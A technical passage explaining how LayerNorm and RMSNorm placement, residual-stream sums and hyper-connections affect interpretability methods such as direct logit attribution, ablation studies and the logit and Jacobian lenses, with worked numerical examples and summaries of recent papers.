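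In 2021 Elhage and colleagues trained small networks without normalization, for which the split is exact. For GPT-2 and later models, the split is a common approximation. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which traces a vision-language model's answers to parts of an image, calls RMSNorm a linear operation and divides each part's contribution by the scale of the complete final vector.

### What the weights can absorb

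Let n be the vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, but before it applies the gain γ and the bias β. If the next layer starts with a matrix W and a bias b, then

    W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) n + (Wβ + b)

Interpretability software can therefore fold γ and β into the next layer by giving that layer a new matrix and a new bias, which leaves the output unchanged for every input.

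Subtracting the mean is also linear, so the weights can absorb it too. One way is to centre everything that writes to the stream by subtracting the mean of each token vector and each output vector from its entries. Every term in the sum then has a mean of zero, and so does the stream. This doesn't change GPT-2's output, because every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm that would have subtracted the mean anyway.

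In a model with RMSNorm, centring changes the output. For example, centring turns (1, 2, 3) into (−1, 0, 1), which changes the output of RMSNorm from (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) to (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A weight-centring routine that works on GPT-2 will therefore damage a Llama or Qwen model.

Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that after folding, only the division is left in either type of normalization. No fixed matrix can replace the division because, unlike a matrix, it discards the vector's length.

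### Attribution and direct effect

Let r be the final residual stream, c one component's contribution to it, N the final normalization and W_U the output matrix, with the gains already folded in. The direct effect of c is the change in the logits when c is taken out and the model normalizes what remains:

    DE(c) = W_U N(r) − W_U N(r − c)

Direct logit attribution keeps the divisor s that the model used for the complete stream:

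    DLA(c) = W_U c / s

The terms need care because Rushing and Nanda, as well as Stolfo and colleagues, use "direct effect" for a quantity with a frozen divisor. Experiments from both groups come up below.

A small example with RMSNorm shows how far apart the two measures can be. The stream is (3, 4), the component is (0, 4), and the logit is the dot product of the normalized stream with (1, 0). The component adds nothing along (1, 0), so its attribution is 0. But removing it shortens the stream:

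    logit with the component:      3 / √12.5 = 0.849
    logit without the component:   3 / √4.5  = 1.414
    direct effect:                 0.849 − 1.414 = −0.566

The component lowers the logit by about 0.57 just by making the stream longer.

In general, let L be the logit, A the component's attribution, s′ the divisor after removal, and k = s/s′ − 1 the proportion by which everything left in the stream grows. Then

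    DE = A − k(L − A)

The error in the attribution is proportional to the rest of the logit, which can be far larger than the component's own share. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a logit of 15, and removing it increases the rest of the logit by 1%. The head's direct effect is 0.1 − 0.01 × 14.9, or about −0.05, so the attribution of 0.1 has the wrong sign even though the scale changed by only about 1%.

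Attribution still has the advantage that its parts sum to the logit. In the example, the other component, (3, 0), has an attribution of 0.849, which brings the total to the logit. The two direct effects, 0.849 and −0.566, sum to 0.283 instead. Attribution divides up a logit, while the direct effect predicts what happens when a component is removed, and people often use attribution to predict the effect of removal. *READ* (2026) measured the mismatch in a video model. Between 32% and 44% of the direction it would normally use to assign credit pointed along the stream. A contribution along the stream should earn no credit, because it changes only the stream's length and leaves the normalized vector unchanged.

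For anyone who wants the direct effect, there is little reason to approximate it. With RMSNorm and d entries per vector,

    s′² = s² − (2 r·c − |c|²) / d

Software can calculate this from stored vectors without running the model again. The formula also shows that removing a component shrinks the divisor when r·c is more than half of |c|². A component that points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream meets this condition.

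### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Another approach is to change the model so that it really does divide by a constant. Heimersheim did this for GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of the residual stream doesn't vary much between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, so replacing it everywhere with an average looked feasible. Doing this in all the LayerNorms at once broke the model, and further training could not repair it, but replacing it in a few places at a time, with training in between, worked.

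Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They began with the LayerNorm before the first MLP layer, replaced its standard deviation with the average over a batch of text, and trained the model for some steps so it could adapt. They did the same for the other MLP layers, then the inputs to the attention queries and keys, then the inputs to the values, and last the normalization before the output matrix. During training, they also penalized differences in standard deviation between tokens. An earlier version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

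The control for each model was a copy trained for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. The table shows the average loss on the Pile, a large text collection, after removing sequences with tokens that never occur in the text used for the extra training.

| Model | Training steps | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
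| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.06 compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Heimersheim estimated that an increase of 0.05 is like shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters to 93 million. The gap is small, but longer training did not close it.

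On the unfiltered Pile, the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, almost entirely because of three sequences out of ten thousand. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The three sequences contained tabs, form feeds and similar tokens in combinations missing from the training text, and the loss on single tokens after them reached hundreds of thousands or millions. The altered model can produce losses this large because it lacks LayerNorm's limit on the size of the logits, which comes from giving all normalized vectors about the same length.

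Baroni and colleagues at first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling." The conference version has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and says only that these models can perform comparably without it. The cautious version is the better reading, because a model that can learn to work without an operation may still have relied on it before. GPT-2 did rely on the division, as its confidence neurons show. This weakens Heimersheim's argument that treating the divisor as constant probably hides nothing important, since a model can learn to work without the division.

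### How wrong the attributions are

Direct logit attribution must be right in the altered models, so they provide a case to check it against. Baroni and colleagues calculated the attribution and direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small for the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average absolute difference between the two by the average absolute direct effect.

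| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58% | 39–75% |
| LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the formulas, because s and s′ are equal when the divisor is constant. The other two intervals overlap so much that the rise from 49% to 58% may be due to chance. The table does show that in the original model, the error is typically about half the size of the effect. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the altered model, although many people had expected it to benefit as well.

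An average error of 49% sounds fatal for a method that people use to find the most important heads, but it need not change their order. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

    DE = (1 + k)A − kL

If every head had the same k, ranking heads by direct effect would give the same order as ranking them by attribution. For example, with a logit of 15 and k = 0.01, three heads with attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have direct effects of 0.355, 0.153 and −0.049. The error is 79% by the measure Baroni and colleagues used, but the order is unchanged. The ranking can change only if removing some heads alters the scale more than removing others. Baroni and colleagues did not report how much the ranking changed in GPT-2.

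The percentage also depends on which output a researcher is explaining. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, but it changes L and therefore the error. Many studies explain the difference between two logits, such as those of two names that could complete a sentence. Any amount shared by both logits cancels in the difference, and what remains is often much smaller than a single logit, so the error may be smaller too. The 49% should not be applied to those studies.

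It should not be applied to Llama or Qwen either. GPT-2 appears to be the only family for which anyone has published this error for individual heads. The formula holds for RMSNorm, but the size of k depends on the length of each head's contribution relative to the whole stream, which has to be measured in each model.

### Neurons that work through the scale

Real models contain components like (0, 4) in the earlier example, which has no attribution but a large effect. Researchers had already found neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 with very long output vectors that barely affect the logits. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so a vector that did nothing should have shrunk.

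*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains why. It calls these neurons entropy neurons; others call them confidence neurons. GPT-2 Small has 768 entries in its residual stream and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so every direction in the stream could in principle influence some logit. But the output matrix maps about a dozen directions to nearly zero, and confidence neurons write almost entirely to those. This increases the length of the residual vector, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

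Suppose the model in the example has only two possible tokens, with logit directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Without the component, the logits are 1.414 and −1.414, and the more likely token has a probability of 94%. With the component, the logits are 0.849 and −0.849, so the same token is still more likely, but its probability falls to 85%.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the LayerNorm divisor can be treated as a constant by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the divisor change and then holding it constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference to the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. It made a large difference for six confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the neuron's effect, so direct logit attribution would have missed these neurons.

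One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is correct but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most when a passage repeats, because the model then becomes very confident about the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues limited the neuron's activation during the repetition to its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%.

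If these neurons work through the division, dividing by a constant should stop them from working, and Baroni and colleagues found that it does. The same three neurons, 1083, 1108 and 3144, rank highest by this definition in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the version without LayerNorm. Replacing all three with their averages in the original lowered entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, it changed neither entropy nor loss. The neurons were also weaker in the control, so some of the change comes from the extra training.

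The altered GPT-2 Medium is overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions is 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Losing the confidence neurons is only part of the explanation. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned control of GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to the level of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06.

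Confidence neurons also occur in models that use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found them in LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified them in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where they were nearly the same before and after instruction training. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling them in models of up to 8 billion parameters shifts how much the model relies on what it has memorized versus what the prompt states. *INTRYGUE* (2026) tested models that answer questions about a supplied text. Replacing the activations of the top 30 confidence neurons with their averages made the answers less uncertain, while doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed almost nothing. Freezing the divisor therefore still hides a mechanism that current models use.

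These results also limit how well the altered GPT-2 models can stand in for the originals. They are convenient for studying how a language model could work, but they lack the original's main use of the final division, and their first token no longer has an unusually long vector. In a related case, *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small models without RMSNorm to get cleaner attributions. When it put RMSNorm back, the same patterns appeared, but the differences between designs were smaller.

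### Self-repair that comes from rescaling

Removing a component often does less damage than its attribution predicts, because later parts of the model change in ways that compensate. This is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed that some of it is a by-product of the division in normalization rather than an ability the model has learned. If an ablation shortens the residual stream vector, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows.

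They demonstrated this in Pythia-160M, where attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a head in the last layer and any self-repair must come from there. For one such head, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which it contributed most to the correct answer. Ablating the head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text made the divisor smaller on 91% of these tokens. Replacing it with its average output did so on 99%, and replacing it with zero did so on all of them. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token although the head's attribution was positive, which is the change of sign in the example with a logit of 15.

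Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect in several model families. On the tokens where a head mattered most, rescaling made up for around 30% of its contribution on average. The ratios for single tokens were often extreme, so they capped each one between 0 and 100%, and they treat the average as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measure of its size. They note that RMSNorm causes the effect in the same way.

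An error of this size may not matter much when mapping a circuit, the set of components behind a particular behaviour. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, and losing a third of the measured effect would not drop them from the list, though it could drop borderline components. Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization during an ablation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes it for the same reason when computing gradients. Holding the divisor constant in these cases is a deliberate control that separates a component's own contribution from the rescaling of everything else.

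### Circuit claims tested again with the scale frozen

The best-known example of self-repair still appears under this control. It comes from a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads write the answer, "Mary", and eight backup heads contribute more to it when the name movers are removed.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, and the attribution of the backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then ranked the other heads by how much each gained in importance. The ranking separated the eight known backups from the rest with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they fixed every LayerNorm divisor at its normal value, the score rose to 0.983.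 The backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. So the backup heads are real, and rescaling had mostly added noise.

A different kind of intervention gives a similar result in newer models with RMSNorm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies how models judge whether a statement is true. In Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, one or two neurons account for more than half of the verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and in stronger versions pushed them further in that direction. Some later neurons that had opposed the verdict then began to support it.

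They measured the final RMSNorm divisor on 50 pairs of statements per model to test whether rescaling could explain this. The remaining contributions changed by between −1% and +8% at the normal strength of the intervention, and by between −11% and +16% at the strongest setting. In the three neurons they examined most closely, one per model, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. Rescaling also cannot explain why opposition turned into support, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

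This low figure is compatible with the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because Ahmad and colleagues replaced one value with another of similar or greater size. The norm of the residual stream therefore did not have to shrink, as it tends to when a component is removed. They recommend keeping the frozen divisor as a control for any experiment that deletes something. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) also froze the final RMSNorm divisor in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and its main effects stayed positive in Qwen and negative in Llama.

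*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traced refusals in OLMo-3 to individual attention heads, but its first set of attributions had to be replaced. OLMo-3 normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the stream. The first calculation left this step out, so the heads' contributions added up to about three times the total they should have explained. Including the divisor for each token brought the ratio to 0.9999. The paper's central finding was identical in both versions because it came from activation patching, which runs the actual model with its normalization included.

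The largest differences come from an experiment on the normalization inside the network. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) deleted four selected entries from the vectors entering the full attention layers of two models. It scored each deletion twice, once with the RMSNorm divisor recalculated and once with the divisor kept at its value from before the deletion. The table shows accuracy on two tests of extracting information from documents.

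| Model | Test | No deletion | Divisor recalculated | Divisor frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | SWDE | 30.5% | 2.3% | 29.7% |
| | FDA | 38.3% | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | SWDE | 53.1% | 41.4% | 19.5% |
| | FDA | 64.8% | 16.4% | 10.9% |

The frozen score on SWDE shows that the smaller model hardly needs the information in those four entries. The damage in the recalculated score came from enlarging everything else, but a researcher who had only that score would conclude that the model needs the four entries. In the larger model, freezing the divisor makes the deletion more harmful, so neither method is always the milder one. A single score could reflect the missing entries, the rescaling, or both, and the only way to tell is to run the deletion both ways.

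## Treating the residual stream as one running sum

Direct logit attribution also needs the residual stream to be a sum of layer outputs, however researchers handle the final division. Pre-norm models satisfy this exactly, while other designs change the terms of the sum. The logit lens depends on the stronger assumption that a middle layer's vector can be read as if it came from the last layer. No equation guarantees this, and the assumption failed for some models even when the method was new.

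### Normalization placement and the sum

Number the attention and MLP layers of a model from 1 to L, and let f_l be the output of layer l. In a pre-norm model, the plain sum is then

    x_L = x_0 + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_L

This holds for every text, but later terms depend on earlier ones. Layer 2 computes f_2 from a stream that already contains f_1, so removing layer 1 would change the later terms too.

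*GeoNorm* (2026) notes that the stream usually grows longer with depth as outputs accumulate. If the token vector and 24 layer outputs all had the same length and were perpendicular to one another, the final stream would be five times as long as the token vector. Each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so an early output makes up less and less of what later layers read. At any one depth, though, the model divides every term by the same number, so the terms keep their proportions.

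Post-norm changes the proportions. With RMSNorm and all gains equal to 1, layer l divides the whole stream by a scale s_l after adding its output:

    x_l = (x_{l−1} + f_l) / s_l

    x_L = x_0/(s_1 s_2 … s_L) + f_1/(s_1 s_2 … s_L) + f_2/(s_2 … s_L) + … + f_L/s_L

Each layer's output is divided by that layer's scale and by the scale of every later layer, so the first layer's output is divided the most times. Suppose the stream enters each of 24 layers with an RMS of 1, and every layer adds a perpendicular vector with an RMS of 0.5. Each scale is then √1.25, and the product of all 24 is about 15. If the layers add vectors with an RMS of 1 on another token, each scale is √2 and the product is 4,096. A first-layer output of the same size therefore contributes about 280 times less to the final vector on the second token. Recording every scale during a run makes it possible to split the final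 vector exactly into layer contributions, but only for that text. Adding up the raw outputs would greatly overstate early layers' contributions.

With sandwich norm, the terms of the sum are the normalized outputs. If u is the layer's raw output, the vector it adds to the stream is

    γ ⊙ u / RMS(u)

Doubling every weight in the layer's output matrix doubles both u and RMS(u), so the stream receives the same vector. The size of those weights therefore no longer shows how much the layer contributes. If all entries of γ were equal, the layer would add a vector of the same length on every token, even on tokens where it had nothing useful to add.

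Because of the division, what a neuron adds to the stream also depends on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose one neuron contributes (3, 0) to u and another contributes (0, 4). With γ all ones, the first neuron adds 0.849 to the first entry of the stream. If the second neuron's activation falls to zero, the first adds 1.414, even though its activation and output vector have not changed. Activation times the length of the output vector is therefore a poor way to compare neurons across tokens or layers in these models.

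| Placement | Models | Vectors that add up to the final stream |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3 | Raw layer outputs |
| Post-norm | Original transformer | Layer outputs, each divided by its own and all later scales |
| Sandwich norm | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | Normalized layer outputs |
| Output normalization only | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | Normalized layer outputs |

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which describes the arrangements in Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, shows how normalizing a layer's output interferes with edits to a model's weights. To stop a layer from writing along a direction r, a researcher can remove r from its output matrix, which makes r · u zero. In a pre-norm model that is enough. In Gemma or OLMo, the stream still receives

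    (γ ⊙ r) · u / RMS(u)

along r. For example, if u is (1, −1) and r points along (1, 1), then r · u is zero. With γ = (1, 2), the vector added to the stream is (1, −2), which has a component of −0.71 along r. The edit works only if the researcher removes γ ⊙ r instead.

Normalization placement does not explain every oddity in these models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) found unusually high values of its depth measure in Gemma 3 12B and 27B. Replacing the normalizations after the attention and MLP layers with the identity in the trained models changed the measurements, but the normalizations turned out not to be the source of the high values.

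### Reading a middle layer with the output matrix

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Splitting the sum at layer l gives

    x_L = x_l + (f_{l+1} + … + f_L)

The logit lens drops the part in brackets and applies the final normalization and output matrix to x_l. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

This reading is informative only if middle layers store information along directions that the output matrix can decode, which the running sum doesn't require. Suppose a middle layer stores a concept along (0, 1), while the output matrix responds only to (1, 0). A later layer can detect the concept and write the matching word along (1, 0). The sum is still exact, but the lens doesn't show the concept until the later layer has run. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, only the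 last layers have to align with the output matrix.

In early use, the lens gave sensible predictions on GPT-2 well before the last layer. On the smaller GPT-Neo models, which EleutherAI released in 2021, it gave extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, and results on the larger ones were only somewhat better. Both families are pre-norm with a single residual stream, so the sum holds equally well in both. People mistook the lens's success on GPT-2 for a general property of transformers.

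In 2023 Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction, the tuned lens. For each layer, it learns a matrix M_l and a vector b_l, then applies the output step to M_l x_l + b_l. It is trained to match the model's final prediction. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the tuned lens gives better-calibrated predictions for intermediate layers. But training it to match the final prediction can hide what an intermediate layer represents. If a layer has computed that Dallas is in Texas and the final answer will be "Austin", the tuned lens scores better in training by showing "Austin", even if the layer currently represents "Texas".

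The right lens for a study therefore depends on its question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) measures how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. It uses the plain logit lens because a trained map would partly show what the stream will become in later layers.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced another correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it gives the change in the final stream at position t′ for a small change in the stream at layer l and position t. The J-lens averages it over a thousand prompts and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t:

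    J_l = average of ∂x_L(t′) / ∂x_l(t)

    J-lens(x_l) = softmax(W_U N(J_l x_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix I gives the logit lens. This choice is sometimes reasonable because the residual stream is a running sum. At a single position, the derivative of x_L with respect to x_l is I plus the derivative of everything the later layers add. The logit lens keeps I and ignores the second term, which tends to matter less when few layers remain.

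In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and the logit lens agreed closely in the last several layers. They diverged in earlier layers, where the J-lens recovered readable content that the logit lens missed. In roughly the first third of the model, even the J-lens gave mostly noise. The Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens tended to show the model's eventual output too early, and they considered it less useful than the logit lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

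An independent test on GPT-2 did not reproduce the J-lens's advantage. At all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 Small it was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after that. Estimating its matrix from 150 prompts instead of 30 barely changed the result. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved its average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the logit lens still did better at every layer. This improvement means that unusual vectors at the start of the text probably distort the average.

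This is a real failure on those models, but the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. A lens also loses points on this test when it shows an intermediate step instead of the next token. The result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens is better on every model, but it provides little evidence about whether the J-lens finds intermediate steps in larger ones.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, measured how much the logit lens and the J-lens differ in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Each lens assigns every word a direction at every layer. The logit lens uses the word's row in the output matrix, and the J-lens uses that row multiplied by J_l. The table shows the average cosine between the two directions for 203 words.

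| Layer | 8 | 20 | 27 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Unrelated directions in this model would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so the two lenses have almost nothing in common at layer 8. The J-lens also counts effects on later words, which may explain part of the difference, though Anthropic's qualitative results held up when its researchers counted only effects at the current position.

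Zahedi and colleagues then edited the stream along each kind of direction. In the first experiment, they added a word's direction at the last token and checked whether the model output that word. The logit lens direction worked for at least 90% of examples from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task, while the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30. This is expected if the stream is a running sum, since a vector added at the last token reaches the output almost unchanged.

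The second experiment changed the information the model reasons from. In prompts that ask for a country's capital, it replaced the country's direction with another country's at the country's token. At layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of cases with J-lens directions and 2% with logit lens directions. A middle layer can thus contain output directions that persist to the end of the model, while the layers after it use quite different directions to identify the country.

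The J-lens also misses some information. For antonyms and translations, swaps along either kind of direction succeeded at most 7% of the time, although copying the whole vector from another prompt worked in 80 to 88% of cases. The vector contained the information, but neither lens identified it. Results were worst for words with many dictionary senses, probably because averaging over contexts keeps only the effects that a word has consistently.

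In DeepSeek V3, the J-lens raises all number tokens together through the first two-thirds of the network. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) therefore ranked numbers only against each other when it compared the lenses on addition problems. Otherwise, a high rank for the correct number could mean only that the lens favours numbers in general.

Correctly reading a word from the residual stream does not show that the model uses it. When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given city, that state or country was readable both at the city and at the answer position. Swapping it at the city could redirect the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the answer position.

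### How hyper-connections update several streams

All of this assumes one vector per token. For the four streams that hyper-connections maintain, *DeepSeek-V4* gives the update as

    X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

X_l is a table with four rows, one per stream, and each row is as long as an ordinary residual vector. A layer does three things with it:

1. It reads. The four numbers in A_l weight the streams and add them into one vector, which the attention or MLP layer F_l normalizes and processes as usual.
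2. It writes. The four numbers in C_l determine how much of the layer's output goes to each stream.
3. It mixes. The 4 × 4 matrix B_l replaces each stream with a weighted average of all four.

The model recomputes all these weights for every token from the current contents of the streams. Read weights lie between 0 and 1, and write weights lie between 0 and 2.

In the original 2024 design, B_l could be any matrix. According to DeepSeek's *mHC* (2026), which introduced the constrained version, this compromised the residual connection's ability to pass its input on unchanged, and training became severely unstable. The constrained version requires B_l to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1. Applying any number of such matrices in succession cannot increase the streams' combined norm.

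### What remains of the running sum

The constraint on the columns has a useful side effect. When the mixing step moves part of one stream into another, the total stays the same. Let S_l be the sum of the four streams and c_l the sum of the four write weights. Then

    S_{l+1} = S_l + c_l f_l

    S_final = 4x_0 + c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_L f_L

The token vector appears four times because the model starts by copying it into every stream. The sum of the streams is therefore still a running sum, but each output has a weight between 0 and 8 that depends on the text.

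In a simple example, two streams hold the numbers 5 and 1. The mixing matrix keeps 90% of each stream and moves 10% to the other, which gives 4.6 and 1.4. The layer's output is 2 and its write weights are 1.5 and 0.2, so the streams become 7.6 and 1.8. Their sum rises from 6 to 9.4, an increase equal to the layer's output times the sum of its write weights (2 × 1.7).

The next layer need not read that sum. With read weights of 0.8 and 0.1, its input is 6.26. In general, layer m receives the output of an earlier layer l multiplied by the number

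    A_m B_{m−1} … B_{l+1} C_l

Every pair of layers has its own multiplier, so a layer's output can be scaled differently for each later layer that reads it. In a pre-norm model with one stream, every later layer receives that output at the same scale before normalization. The multipliers here are never negative, so they can shrink an output but can't change its sign.

DeepSeek-V4 satisfies the column condition only approximately. To construct B_l, it makes all entries positive and then alternately rescales the columns and rows, 20 times each. It rescales the rows last, so each row sums to 1, but the column sums may be slightly off. For an exact split, researchers need to record the matrices the model used instead of relying on the formula for S.

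The output also comes from a learned step that combines the streams at the end, rather than from S. If this step weighted all streams equally, normalization would cancel the common factor and S would determine the prediction, but the learned weights need not be equal. As Raschka explains, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no separate step and reuses read weights that its last layer produces. Direct logit attribution needs the final combining weights in both models.

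The logit lens has no obvious input in such a model. One could apply it to a single stream, to S, or to the combination that the final step would make, and these three inputs can lead to different predicted words.

### What the streams do in trained models

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and released it for others to study. They ran the model normally, stored its streams and held the mixing matrices fixed. Then they set two streams to zero at one layer and measured the KL divergence between the normal and altered predictions. They restored one of the two streams and calculated what share of the divergence disappeared. The table gives this share as a percentage, averaged over layers.

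| Streams removed | First stream restored | Second stream restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

Peng and colleagues describe streams 0 and 2 as functionally redundant because restoring either one can repair most of the damage. They contrast this pair with streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 helps 15.9 points more than restoring stream 1. Restoring stream 0 or stream 2 beats restoring stream 1 by even more, 26 and 23 points respectively, so the clearest pattern is that stream 1 matters least. Similarity measures would not have revealed this, since some streams with similar contents had unequal effects.

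Redundancy is harder to establish from these numbers. Suppose the divergence grows with the square of the change, and two streams push the prediction equally far in the same direction. Restoring one stream halves the change and removes 75% of the divergence, even though each stream supplied half of the signal. Recoveries of 75% and 81% are close to this. The calculation is rough because setting whole streams to zero is a large change, but it shows that a high recovery does not necessarily mean one stream can replace the other.

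The model also passed the knowledge check on too few factual prompts for the usual tests, only 65 of 21,919 (0.3%). Peng and colleagues therefore measured shifts in the whole distribution of next tokens instead of changes in correct answers, so their results cannot show which stream carries a fact.

Other small models developed one dominant stream. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied four-stream models in which one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. They also trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs all four streams from one set of features. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged mainly to the same dominant stream. The researchers attribute this to the streams starting as identical copies, since a stream with a small early advantage can keep gaining.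 Giving each copy slightly different learned scales reduced the dominance and improved predictions. In a model with one dominant stream, single-stream methods might work tolerably well on that stream alone.

DeepSeek-V4 did not collapse this way. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 blocks and 284 billion parameters. They calculated an effective number of streams, 1/Σp², where p is each stream's share of the weight. Equal shares give 4, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, but the preferred streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated 32 of the 44 reads in the first 22 blocks, and streams 2 and 3 dominated 36 of the 42 reads after that. At 38% of layers, the largest read weight and the largest write weight were on different streams. Following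 only one stream would therefore miss much of the computation.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the weights in the trained model and measured perplexity and the average score on six benchmarks.

| Change | Perplexity | Average score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights | +2.4% | −0.38 |
| Keep the three largest write weights | +2.7% | −0.05 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | +12.1% | −2.92 |
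| Keep the two largest write weights | +14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in blocks 22–42 | +1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in blocks 0–21 | +41.4% | Not reported |
| Same average mixing for every token in blocks 0–21 | +0.2% | −0.25 |

A model can need more than two streams even when their effective number is two. Keeping only the two largest write weights reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 96% to 58%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 85%. Testing only general knowledge would have missed how much the other two streams matter for mathematics.

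Mixing is less of a problem for interpretability. In the second half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the streams barely mix, so the model behaves there much like one with four separate running sums, each with its own write weights. Mixing matters a great deal in the first half, but one fixed matrix per layer reproduces nearly all of its benefit. Researchers could therefore replace the changing matrices with constants and lose little accuracy in tracing outputs on ordinary text, although the read and write weights would still vary from token to token.

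Mixing close to the identity also appears in smaller models. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) found it in three variants of the constrained design. When Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with mixing allowed only in every sixth layer, perplexity on text like the training data barely changed.

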